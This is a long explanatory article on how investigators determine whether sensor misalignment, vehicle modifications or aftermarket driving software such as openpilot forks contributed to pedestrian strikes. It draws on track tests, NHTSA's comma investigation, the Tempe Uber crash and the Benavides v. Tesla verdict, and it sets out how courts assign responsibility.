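Radar measures distance directly, so a car that combines the two sensors may avoid this mistake. But a kit that raises the front of a truck can also tilt the radar, pointing it too high or too low and delaying braking, according to Modern Tire Dealer's *Ride Height and ADAS on Modified Light Trucks*. According to trade figures cited by McCarthy and Deans, a radar misaligned by 1 degree loses about 10 percent of its effective range, and one misaligned by 3 degrees loses half.

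**Wheels and tires.** Larger tires raise the car and can make its speed reading too low. If the tires are 5 percent larger in diameter and nobody has updated the speedometer setting, a car that records 35 mph from its wheel sensors is traveling at about 37 mph. The speed recorded by the EDR can be wrong for the same reason, so investigators should measure the tires before using it. The same braking torque also produces about 5 percent less force at the road, so the brakes must apply more torque to slow the car at the same rate.

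**Bumpers, paint and wraps.** Front radar often sits behind the bumper cover, where metallic paint, filler or a thick wrap can absorb, reflect or bend its signal. Suppose the crossover's new cover lets through 70 percent of the signal. The signal crosses the cover on the way out and again on the way back, so 49 percent is left. Because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, the radar's maximum range falls much less:

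0.49^(1/4) ≈ 0.84

A radar that could detect a person at 60 meters through the factory cover would still detect one at about 50 meters with the weakened signal, far more than the 21 meters that mattered here. A weakened signal alone would therefore not explain a missed detection well. A cover that bent the beam or reflected it back into the sensor could explain it better.

Inspectors have lacked a standard way to measure this. In June 2026, the parts maker MAHLE and the electronics company Rohde & Schwarz announced equipment for testing sensors behind repaired vehicle body parts, according to Microwave Journal.

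A front bar or an extra lamp can block a sensor or reflect its signal, and a heavy bar can also lower the car's nose. Replacement headlights change how well the camera can detect pedestrians at night. Weaker brakes do not affect detection, but they can make AEB brake too late, because the software may wait until the last moment at which the factory brakes could stop the car. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems & Aftermarket-Modified Vehicle Compliance* (Waraniak, McSweeney and colleagues, 2020) reports that lift kits and heavier wheels can make electronic stability control less effective.

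### When the car corrects itself

Many cars adjust their camera calibration while driving. According to McCarthy and Deans, the software keeps calculating the camera's angles from the road scene, compares them with the stored values and makes small corrections. These corrections compensate for a heavy load or worn suspension.

Self-calibration could correct the camera's 1-degree error if the error is steady and within the system's limits, and if the car has since driven far enough on clearly marked roads. The drive home from the windshield shop may be too short. Self-calibration cannot correct a loose camera whose angle keeps changing, or restore a radar signal that the bumper blocks. The limits vary by manufacturer and are usually secret, so the investigator should ask for a history of the stored camera angles. If they changed after the repair and then settled, the software probably adapted.

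Automatic correction can also fail in more advanced systems. *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes software that estimated a lidar's sideways misalignment well but performed poorly when the sensor was rotated about its forward axis. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) addresses the danger that software will apply a harmful correction when its confidence score is unreliable. A car's record that it adjusted a sensor therefore does not prove that the adjustment was correct.

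### What track tests have measured

The clearest evidence on pedestrians comes from DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company. DEKRA's *Correctly adjusted sensors essential for safety* (2023) describes tests of three cars, each with its front camera first correctly aligned and, for comparison, misaligned too slightly for the car to report a fault. All three cars stopped for a pedestrian dummy at 20, 40 and 60 km/h when the camera was aligned. With the camera misaligned, all three would have hit the dummy at 60 km/h, and two neither warned nor braked at 40 km/h. DEKRA did not publish the misalignment angles.

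Newer DEKRA tests found a much smaller effect. Föll (2026), in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, reports that a camera can shift by 3 to 5 degrees without an error message. In the tests, a child dummy came out from behind parked cars as a test car approached at 30 km/h. Misalignment delayed braking by fractions of a second, which could make the car stop a few centimeters farther on. These tests used a single car with both a camera and radar, which may explain some of the difference.

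IIHS had earlier found a large effect from a much smaller angle. It drove a 2016 Honda Civic at 25 mph toward a stationary obstacle, with these results according to Huetter:

| Camera | Warning before impact | Braking before impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 3.4 seconds | 1.5 seconds | Avoided the obstacle |
| 0.4° to the left | 3.3 seconds | 1.5 seconds | No collision reported |
| On a badly positioned bracket | 3.0 seconds | 1.3 seconds | Hit it at 5 mph |
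| 0.6° to the right | 2.8 seconds | 0.9 seconds | Hit it at 20 mph |

McCarthy and Deans report that after recalibration, the Civic began braking 1.47 to 1.53 seconds before impact, compared with 1.47 to 1.48 seconds originally. But these results cover only the camera on the bad bracket and the camera aimed left. A dealer skipped steps in the calibration procedure and failed to calibrate the camera aimed right, which had performed worst. IIHS believed a proper calibration would have worked but never tested this.

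The angle alone evidently does not predict the effect, so an investigator needs tests on the same model, ideally with the same sensors and software version.

#### Raised and lowered vehicles

Most published tests of ride height involve the Specialty Equipment Market Association (SEMA), the US trade association for companies that modify vehicles. In *Effect of Aftermarket Suspension Modifications on ADAS Functionality of Five Light Vehicles*, Bastiaan, Morales and Muller (2026) tested four pickups and an SUV with suspensions ranging from lowered to a 6-inch lift. They included pedestrian AEB and compared the modified vehicles' average responses with those of the stock vehicles. They concluded that modified vehicles would probably keep their driver-assistance functions, but that performance would vary more with a 6-inch lift.

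*Effect of Aftermarket Modifications on ADAS Functionality* (Bastiaan, Muller and Morales, 2025) found that a modified Ford F-150 performed comparably to a stock one, although some averages differed. The study added a pedestrian test to the procedures from an earlier study of a Chevrolet Silverado. On that Silverado, 3.5-inch and 6-inch lifts both delayed forward-collision warnings, FenderBender reported. A stock Ford Bronco stopped about 8.5 feet short of a stationary vehicle, while raised versions stopped 4 to 5 feet short, according to Autobody News.

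Morales and Muller work for SEMA, which has an interest in showing that modified vehicles are safe. DEKRA has the opposite interest because it sells inspections and wants them to include sensor checks. Their results are still compatible, because SEMA recalibrated its vehicles after modifying them and DEKRA left its cameras misaligned. Together, the results suggest that a moderate lift may matter less than whether somebody recalibrated the sensors afterward.

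No published test appears to measure that directly. McCarthy and Deans found no objective tests of vehicles whose ride height had been altered without recalibration, and SEMA's newer studies do not provide any. SEMA tested popular trucks, so its results are weak evidence about a lowered crossover. SEMA News' *SEMA Garage Research Examines ADAS Functionality and Aftermarket Modifications* (2024) warns against applying the Silverado results even to another Silverado.

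The closest substitute is TRL's unpublished work on AEB. Its engineers placed the calibration target as low as it could go with calibration still succeeding, which resembles calibrating a raised car. In tests with a stationary target, AEB then activated very late or not at all, and the car hit the target more often. A calibration can therefore pass the car's own checks and still make AEB work less well.

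There is even less evidence on bumpers and front bars. IIHS tried different paints, repairs and a bumper sticker over the rear radar of a Toyota Prius, and many of the combinations produced no cross-traffic alert. That test covered only the rear radar's detection of approaching cars. Transport for NSW, an Australian state agency, tested front bars, driving lights and raised suspensions with adult and child dummies, but had released no results when McCarthy and Deans wrote in December 2023.

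#### Problems after ordinary repairs

IIHS's *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* (2023) describes a survey of nearly 500 drivers who had had a crash-avoidance feature repaired. About half reported problems afterward. The share was two-thirds among drivers whose repair involved a windshield replacement and nearly three-quarters among those with crash damage.

About two-thirds of the drivers said the repair had included calibration, and these drivers reported more problems than the rest. Calibration may have gone wrong in some of these cases, but the difficult repairs may also have been the ones that required it. The survey relies on what owners noticed, so it cannot show how common the problems are among all cars, as Autobody News' *IIHS Research Scientist* points out. Owners may also miss a fault in AEB because they rarely see it working. IIHS does not appear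 to have published a newer survey of this kind, but *Calibration costs are reshaping auto physical damage claims* (Recamara, 2026) reports research suggesting that many cars that need calibration after a repair do not get it.

These figures are a reason to inspect a repaired car carefully. They do not give the probability that a repair caused a particular strike.

### Testing causation with an exemplar vehicle

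An exemplar test repeats the approach to the pedestrian with an undamaged car of the same model. The car should match the crash car's sensors, software version, settings, tires and load. Investigators run the test with the car in three states: unmodified, modified as the crash car was, and modified but recalibrated by the manufacturer's procedure.

The second state is the hardest to reproduce. Investigators need the crash car's own parts if they survived, or identical ones, and the calibration angles that the crash car had stored. Otherwise, the exemplar may be better or worse aligned than the crash car was. If investigators cannot copy the angles, they can repeat the owner's sequence of work and then drive the car until self-calibration settles. Finally, they should restore the exemplar to its factory condition and repeat the first runs to check that worn brakes or warm tires have not changed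 the results.

The dummy's path should come from the reconstruction. For the crossover, the dummy would walk out from behind a van at 1.5 m/s as the car approached at 35 mph. Light, weather and clothing need to match too. In simulated rain, 17 percent of test runs at 25 mph and 33 percent at 35 mph ended in a collision, according to the American Automobile Association (AAA)'s *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021). A dirty windshield caused no collisions. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) lists low light and high-visibility clothing as possible difficulties for pedestrian AEB.

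A modified vehicle could pass a standard post-modification check and still miss a pedestrian at night. The *ADAS Modifications Code of Conduct* (2026) from AAAA, Australia's aftermarket trade association, calls for an AEB test after changes such as a front bar, altered brakes, or a ride-height change of more than 50 mm. The test uses a car or a car-shaped target on a dry road.

The results of the three states can form several patterns:

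| Unmodified | Modified | Modified and recalibrated | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Hits | Stops | Poor alignment made the difference, and calibration would have prevented the strike |
| Stops | Hits | Hits | The part itself made the difference, or calibration could not compensate for it |
| Stops | Stops | Hits | The new calibration was wrong or did not suit the modified car |
| Stops | Stops | Stops | The modification did not cause the strike, or the test left out something that did |
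| Hits | Hits at the same speed | Hits at the same speed | The modification made no difference |
| Hits slowly | Hits faster | Hits slowly | Poor alignment made the impact worse but did not cause the contact |

As with replay, each state needs several runs. DEKRA used five per scenario, with a robot driving the car. Suppose the modified car hits the dummy in all five runs and the unmodified car in none. If the modification had no effect, all five collisions would fall in the modified group by chance only 1 time in 252. Three collisions with the modified car and one with the unmodified car would be far weaker evidence, since chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 26 percent of the time.

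An obvious modification can still be irrelevant. The crossover's driver was pressing the accelerator, so investigators should repeat the runs with the pedal in the logged position. If the unmodified car also fails to brake in those runs, the bumper cover and lowered suspension made no difference to the braking.

If the unmodified car brakes, investigators should test the bumper cover, the suspension and the worn pads separately and then together. Pads that halve the braking force would have raised the impact speed from under 14 mph to about 26 mph for a system that reacts in half a second. Testing only the bumper on an exemplar car with new brakes would therefore exaggerate how much the original cover could have helped the pedestrian.

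## Add-on driving systems and altered software

An owner can also change how a car drives without altering its suspension or bumper. An add-on driving system steers, accelerates or brakes through the car's existing controls, and the owner can fit or remove one in minutes. While it is fitted, the car has a second camera and a second driving program. Before investigators can test the device's effect, they have to find out which program was controlling the steering, accelerator and brakes.

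### How openpilot controls a car

The US company comma.ai, which the hacker George Hotz founded in 2015, develops openpilot and sells the hardware that runs it. Its newest device, the comma four, costs $999 and mounts on the windshield. It contains cameras and a computer, and a wiring harness connects it to the car, according to 汽车商业评论. openpilot analyzes the camera images and reads the car's speed, steering and cruise-control status. It sends requests to steer, speed up or slow down to the factory controllers, which carry them out, so compatible cars usually need to have electric power steering and adaptive cruise control already. openpilot supports more than 350 models from 27 carmakers, according to TechRadar's *Comma's self-driving car kit faces federal probe*.

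These requests travel over the CAN bus, the network on which a car's computers exchange short messages. A CAN message has a label for its type but normally no proof of which computer sent it. A factory module's record of a steering request may therefore not show whether the request came from the carmaker's software or the add-on.

On models where openpilot only keeps the car centered in its lane, the factory cruise control controls following distance and braking. Two perception systems can then run at once, and each log covers only what its own system detected.

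| Arrangement | Who or what steers | Who or what controls speed | Where to look first if the car did not brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on controls both | Add-on | Add-on | Add-on's log |
| Add-on only steers | Add-on | Factory cruise control | Car's own modules |
| Add-on is on but not engaged | Driver or factory system | Driver or factory system | Car's own modules |

Suppose a car with the second arrangement hits a pedestrian. The add-on's log might show that openpilot detected her in good time, but openpilot had no control over the brakes, so an investigator who read only that log would be examining the wrong system.

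A second stack can also provide a useful check. If the add-on was on but not driving the car, its camera may have filmed the strike. If the add-on was driving, the factory radar may have detected someone the add-on missed.

comma limits how sharply openpilot can steer and brake, so that a driver has time to correct a mistake. The limit on braking also lengthens the stop. Suppose an add-on can slow the car at no more than 3.5 m/s², a common limit for adaptive cruise control. From 70 mph (31.3 m/s), it needs:

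31.3² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 140 meters

Hard braking at 8 m/s² stops the vehicle in about 61 meters. The add-on must start braking more than twice as far away, or the driver or factory AEB must supply the remaining braking.

According to 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026), openpilot accepts a set speed of up to 90 mph on any road but does not recognize traffic lights or stop signs. If a car under its control ran a red light and hit someone in the crosswalk, the software might have worked as its developers intended. Investigators would have to ask whether the driver knew that it does not recognize traffic lights.

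### NHTSA's investigation of comma

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26007) of openpilot and about 30,000 comma three, comma 3X and comma four devices. Lambert reports that the agency had learned of five crashes through Standing General Order reports, a consumer complaint and contacts with police. Three people died in two of the crashes, and 11 others were injured in four of the five.

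All five cars hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane, so the crashes are weak evidence of how well openpilot detects pedestrians. But they raise the same questions about control, software versions and factory braking that a pedestrian strike would.

NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". That wording covers two failures. The software may have missed the vehicle ahead, or detected it but braked too late or too gently.

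It is also unclear whether openpilot was driving in each crash. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* describes the system as "powered on or engaged" in all five crashes, while Lambert writes that NHTSA has confirmed it was on or engaged in "multiple crashes". Both descriptions could include a device that was on but not driving.

#### The Louisiana crash

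One of the two fatal crashes happened in February 2026 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty marked police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with another crash. Two of the RAV4's back-seat passengers died, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. The RAV4's device appears to have been running FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot.

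comma itself told NHTSA that the device appeared to be running third-party software. The company has an interest in that answer, although the device's files could confirm it. Even a confirmed fork would not rule out a fault in comma's work, because a fork can keep much of the original code. Investigators would have to compare the two versions and find out who wrote the part that failed. NHTSA has said that some of the other crashes may also involve forks.

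Two of the three deaths occurred in the Louisiana crash, and the third occurred in another. Lambert found four of the five crash reports in NHTSA's public data, and the Louisiana crash was the only fatal one among them. The missing report therefore probably describes the third death.

#### What comma promised and what it warned about

NHTSA's opening document quotes comma's advertising, including "hands free driving for the car you already have" and a claim that the software can drive for hours without intervention. In its fine print, comma requires the driver to stay alert and be ready to take over at all times. The company also acknowledges on its website that stationary vehicles in the same lane can affect openpilot's cruise control, and that openpilot limits its braking when a sudden stop is needed.

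These warnings describe the kind of crash NHTSA is investigating. They support comma's position that drivers had to watch for stopped vehicles, but they also show that comma knew of the weakness while it advertised hours of driving without intervention. Investigators should find out which of these statements the driver had seen. A passenger or someone who borrowed the car may have seen none of them.

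Factory systems have a similar weakness. In the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes that the NTSB investigated, Fords hit stationary vehicles while Ford's own partial automation was engaged. The type of crash alone therefore does not show that an add-on performed worse than the factory system it replaced.

Neither comma nor Hotz, who stepped back from running the company in 2022, had answered TechCrunch's questions when it published its report. The case still appeared to be at its first stage in early December. The ten newest investigations in an NHTSA list opened between October 23 and November 19, and none concerns comma.

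#### The 2016 letter

NHTSA had challenged comma once before, in October 2016, when it wrote to the company about the safety of its planned first product, the comma one. The company canceled the product on October 28. Fortune (2016) reported that Hotz complained there had been "no attempt at a dialog" and wrote that he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers. In January 2016, California's DMV had sent him a cease-and-desist letter. He had replied that the state's requirements did not apply because the comma one was not fully self-driving.

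After canceling the product, comma released its code so that people could build their own devices, according to Carscoops. It later returned to selling hardware. The letter therefore stopped the product but did not keep the software off the road, and the open code allowed others to make forks. A recall today could be similarly limited, because an update to comma's official version would not necessarily reach devices running someone else's fork.

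### Establishing what the add-on was doing

Investigators should first establish whether the device was powered, whether it was engaged, and whether it was sending commands that the car followed. A lit screen in a police photograph shows only that the device had power. The device's log should show whether openpilot was engaged and what it requested, and the car's modules should show how the steering, motor and brakes responded. According to comma, drivers can take back control by pressing either pedal or the cancel button, so the timeline of who or what was controlling the car should include those inputs too.

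A device can also affect a car without driving it. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a petition about an aftermarket breathalyzer that prevents a drunk driver from starting the car. The petitioner alleges that it distracts drivers who have to repeat the test while driving, and cites owners who reported stalled engines and a loss of steering and braking assistance. NHTSA has not decided whether these claims are right, but they are a reason to inspect the wiring and power supply of any add-on, even one that was not engaged.

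Investigators next need to determine which software was running. The name on the screen is not enough to identify it, because an owner may have changed a fork after installing it. Investigators can find such changes by comparing the files copied from the device with the developer's published code.

A vehicle without a comma device may still have been running openpilot, since 快科技 reports that some owners run the software on a phone. If somebody removed an add-on after the crash, a windshield mount or an unexplained harness behind the mirror may be the only sign of it.

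Investigators then have to establish whether factory AEB was still active. An add-on that only steers may not affect AEB, but one that also controls speed may block or replace messages from the module that commands emergency braking. The EDR may record whether AEB was on, as it did in the two Fords, and the dashboard may have displayed a warning. If these records are missing, investigators can test an exemplar vehicle with the same device, software and settings to see whether AEB still works.

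Devices from comma use a camera to monitor the driver for distraction and drowsiness. Investigators should determine whether the camera had a clear view of the driver, what alerts it triggered, and whether the fork had changed the rules for triggering them. Some owners also use devices or altered software to defeat driver monitoring. If investigators find either, they cannot rely on log entries that show the driver was attentive. They also cannot assume that a working monitor would have prevented the strike, because its first alert might have come too late.

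### The Tempe car's missing safeguard

The Uber crash in Tempe provides unusually good evidence about the effect of switching off factory automatic braking. While Uber's own system was driving, the company kept off City Safety, the Volvo system that warns the driver and brakes for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

Volvo and Uber explained to the NTSB that both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misinterpret the other's signals. They also said Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between commands from two systems.

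Volvo simulated the crash 20 times, varying the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle and assuming perfect sensors and an operator who did nothing. In the simulations, its City Safety system detected the danger when the pedestrian was 50 meters away. It would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it.

In the 17 simulations without a collision, the SUV slowed enough to give the pedestrian time to walk out of the way, so it did not have to stop before reaching her path.

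A rough calculation supports the result. According to the speeds in Uber's log, the SUV was about 26 meters from the point of impact 1.4 seconds before it. Tempe police determined that the SUV could brake there at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². From its speed of about 43.6 mph (19.5 m/s), it therefore needed:

19.5² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 meters

That leaves about 5 meters, or a quarter of a second, for braking force to build up. Even if the brakes took a little longer, the SUV would have been going slowly when it reached her.

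City Safety's stated limits suggest a less favorable outcome than the simulations. Its pedestrian function worked up to 43 mph and could reduce speed by at most 28 mph. The SUV was going slightly faster than 43 mph when braking would have begun, and the maximum reduction would have left it at about 15 mph. The impacts in the other three simulations were all below 10 mph. The SUV was already slowing for a planned turn, which may partly explain why the simulated impacts were slower.

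Physical tests are useful here because their results do not depend on assuming perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, drove the same model as the Tempe SUV, at the same speed, toward a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test program, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. This is helpful evidence about City Safety, although the Tempe SUV was going faster than that.

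On this evidence, the pedestrian would probably have survived if City Safety had been working. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety and made testing riskier.

A but-for test also has to specify what else changes. Uber could not safely have turned on City Safety that night without other changes, because the radars might have interfered with each other. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on rules for competing brake commands, which allowed both systems to run together. A realistic comparison is therefore a vehicle on which Uber had already done this work, or one it kept off public roads until the work was finished.

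In other crashes, factory braking would have made no difference. NHTSA investigated a collision between a Volkswagen and a Nissan and concluded that the Volkswagen's system would neither have warned the driver nor braked, because the car was going faster than the system's limit for responding to a stationary object. If an add-on had disabled that system, the loss of the system would not have been a but-for cause of the crash. Investigators of the Louisiana crash would likewise need to know the RAV4's speed and the operating limits of Toyota's system before they could blame any loss of factory automatic emergency braking.

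### Testing an add-on in an invented strike

Suppose a sedan is traveling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) at night, with a software fork controlling its steering and speed. A man crossing the road is in view for the last 50 meters of the car's approach. The driver is looking at a phone. The fork detects the man and brakes gently, but the car hits him at 13 mph.

The device maker's official software can also control this car's speed, but it leaves factory AEB on. A code change by the fork's author turns AEB off. In tests with an exemplar vehicle, both versions started braking 30 meters from the man, at 3.5 m/s². Factory AEB brakes at 8 m/s² when the impact is 1.15 seconds away. An attentive driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then also brakes at 8 m/s².

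| Who or what responds | Braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factory system alone | AEB brakes hard from 18 meters | Stops about 3 meters short |
| Official add-on software | Add-on brakes gently from 30 meters; AEB brakes hard from about 13 | Stops about 5 meters short |
| Fork | Add-on brakes gently from 30 meters; AEB is off | Hits the man at 13 mph |
| Attentive driver using the fork | Add-on brakes gently from 30 meters; driver brakes hard from about 27 | Stops about 13 meters short |

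The fork's result follows from its limited braking:

√(15.6² − 2 × 3.5 × 30) ≈ 5.8 m/s, or 13 mph

The change that turned off AEB and the driver's inattention are both but-for causes of this strike. The fork and the official version detected the man at the same distance, so an investigator who looked only for a detection error would find nothing wrong with the fork.

The result depends heavily on whether AEB works in the dark. Suppose further tests show that it would not have detected the man, and that the factory cruise control does not brake for pedestrians. The car would then have hit him at 35 mph with the factory system alone, and at 13 mph with either version of the add-on. The fork's change would have made no difference, and the add-on would have reduced the force of the impact.

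With other results, investigators would focus on different people. The next table assumes that the crashed car was running a fork and that an attentive driver would have stopped in time, so the driver's inattention is a but-for cause in every row.

| Factory system alone | Official add-on software | Fork | Whose work or choices to examine next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | Hits | The fork's author, and the owner who installed it |
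| Stops | Hits | Hits | The device maker, if the fork kept the code that failed; the owner who fitted the device |
| Hits | Stops | Hits | The fork's author, who may have removed an improvement; the carmaker, if its system should have stopped |
| Hits | Hits | Hits | The carmaker, if its system should have stopped; possibly all the developers, if their systems share a weakness |
| Stops | Stops | Stops | The owner's settings or installation, or something that the test did not reproduce |

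If even an attentive driver would have hit the man, investigators should look again at the car's speed, the sightlines and his movements.

The same result can also implicate more than one person. Suppose the fork turns off AEB only when the owner selects an option, and it displays a warning on the screen. The fork's author provided the option and the owner selected it, so tests of the car cannot establish how responsibility should be divided between them. If the owner lent the car to a friend, the friend may not have known that AEB was off.

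If the owner erased the device after the crash, investigators may not know whether it was running the fork or the official version, but they can test both. If the car hits the dummy with both versions, the choice of version probably did not matter, although the cause could still lie in code that only one of them contains. If the car hits the dummy only with the fork, the result is consistent with the fork having been installed, but a local change to the official software could have had the same effect.

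The two sets of records may also conflict. The add-on's log might contain a braking request while the car's brake module recorded no increase in pressure. The request may never have reached the module, or the module may have rejected it because the carmaker did not design it to accept such a request. A faulty brake could also be the cause. Investigators would need a recording of the messages on the car's network to distinguish these possibilities, and many cars do not keep one.

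## From causes to legal responsibility

The tests in the invented sedan case showed that the driver's inattention and the software change that turned off AEB were both but-for causes of the strike. A court also has to decide whether the people behind those causes acted wrongly or sold something defective, and how much each must pay. The answers depend on the country and, within the United States, on the state.

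### From several causes to percentages

In an ordinary injury claim, the injured person must prove negligence by showing that the driver owed her a duty of care, drove less carefully than a reasonable person would have, and so caused her a foreseeable injury. Of these elements, the but-for test covers only causation.

A product claim concerns the condition of the product, and in most US states the injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a radar bracket that left the factory bent. A design defect affects every car built to that design, as when the software never brakes for pedestrians while the driver is pressing the accelerator. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger that users would not recognize.

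Florida courts use two tests for a product defect, which business groups supporting Tesla describe in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Both tests depend on what engineers knew when the company made the product.

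A company's later fix can help an investigator explain a crash, but Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents a plaintiff from using it to prove negligence or a defect. For example, Uber's software changes after the Tempe crash help to explain that crash, but a plaintiff would have needed other evidence that the original software was defective.

After jurors decide who is legally responsible, they usually divide the fault into percentages. If they assign the pedestrian 20 percent, she loses 20 percent of her damages. In California, she could recover something even if she was 90 percent at fault. Most states bar her claim once her share reaches 50 or 51 percent. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still generally bar it if she was negligent at all.

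These percentages are judgments, so investigators can't calculate them from a log or simulation. In *Jackson v Murray*, a 13-year-old girl in Scotland stepped out from behind her school minibus and a car hit her at about 50 mph. The trial judge assigned her 90 percent of the responsibility, an appeal court reduced it to 70, and the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50 in 2015. The courts had the same facts but weighed her carelessness against the driver's speed differently.

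### Criminal charges

A prosecutor has to prove that a particular person is guilty, and a homicide charge usually requires more than ordinary carelessness. The victim's own carelessness does not reduce the driver's guilt by a percentage, although it can matter to causation and sentencing.

Prosecutors have mostly charged the person who was supposed to be watching the road. In the Tempe case, they found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment and received three years' probation. In Gardena, California, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people. Its driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and also received probation. The Katy driver's manslaughter charge follows the same pattern, although prosecutors say he overrode the automation.

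A company may be easier to prosecute for what it tells investigators than for how its software drives. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence the federal investigation of its San Francisco crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Because the case was about a report that omitted the dragging, prosecutors did not have to show that the software's mistake was a crime.

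### Using an NTSB finding in court

NTSB rules allow a manufacturer's engineers to help gather facts but exclude lawyers, insurers and anyone representing a claimant. The board needs the engineers' technical help, but people seeking damages have no chance to cross-examine witnesses or otherwise test the evidence during the investigation.

Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), no part of an NTSB report on an accident may be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident. Under the board's regulations, this ban covers the report that contains its conclusions and probable cause, but courts may admit the separate factual reports by its investigators. Those investigators may testify about what they saw and measured, usually in a deposition, but may not give opinions about the cause. The statute mentions only civil suits, so it does not itself determine what evidence a criminal court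 may admit.

Therefore, neither the family in the Katy case nor Tesla can use the board's eventual probable cause finding to persuade jurors. Both sides need the pedal data, the street video and experts who can explain them.

The board's distinctions may also be unimportant in civil law. In Tempe, the NTSB separated the operator's inattention from Uber's failures of supervision. But a US employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work, so Uber could have owed damages even if only the operator had been at fault. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within weeks.

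### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

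McGee had been pressing the accelerator, and he admitted that he had been distracted. He settled with the plaintiffs separately, so the case against Tesla was about whether the company shared responsibility for a crash he had plainly helped to cause.

#### The missing data

The parties argued for years about whether Tesla had the car's most useful record, a "collision snapshot" containing video and data from the car's sensors and controls. The car had sent the snapshot to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find this data. A Florida Highway Patrol investigator had taken the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service center for help, where a technician told him that the computer's data was corrupted.

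The plaintiffs' experts later made a forensic copy of the computer's memory. With help from a hacker known online as greentheonly, they recovered data from the crash and traces of the snapshot, including evidence that the car had uploaded it. Tesla then found the file on its own servers. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding the data, while Tesla said it had made honest mistakes.

The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that the car had detected the obstacles ahead but neither braked nor warned McGee in time. Without that data, the jury would have had much less evidence of what the software had detected. The experts found it only because the police had kept the computer.

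US courts can punish a party that loses electronic evidence, but the strongest penalties require proof of intent. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost data were unfavorable only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of them. A plaintiff may struggle to prove such intent when a company deleted the data routinely.

#### The theory against Tesla

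The plaintiffs argued that the Model S was defective because it lacked three features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists in its brief:

- geofencing, which would have stopped Autopilot from working on that road;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that its marketing encouraged too much trust. Their lead lawyer told jurors that even the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

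The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. Braking for objects outside the lane could also cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. It adds that a company need not warn drivers that looking for a phone at speed is dangerous.

General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, which used a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways, since 2017, so two of the three features were technically possible. That weakens the argument about industry custom, as does the fact that the risk-utility test does not require an alternative design to be common. But the plaintiffs still had to show that a missing feature would have changed the outcome, and McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, though he might also have kept his eyes on the road.

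The Chamber also writes that McGee "overrode every safety feature" of the car, but pressing the accelerator overrode only the cruise control, according to Marquette University Law School's account of the trial evidence. This matters because a driver who has taken over completely is in a different position from one whose car is still steering for him.

#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. McGee bore the other 67 percent. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Dividing the total by 0.33 gives the full loss:

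$42.6 million / 0.33 ≈ $129 million

In Florida each defendant generally pays only its own share, so Tesla did not owe the other $86 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. That brought the total against Tesla to about $243 million.

Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict, objecting, among other things, that jurors had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict.

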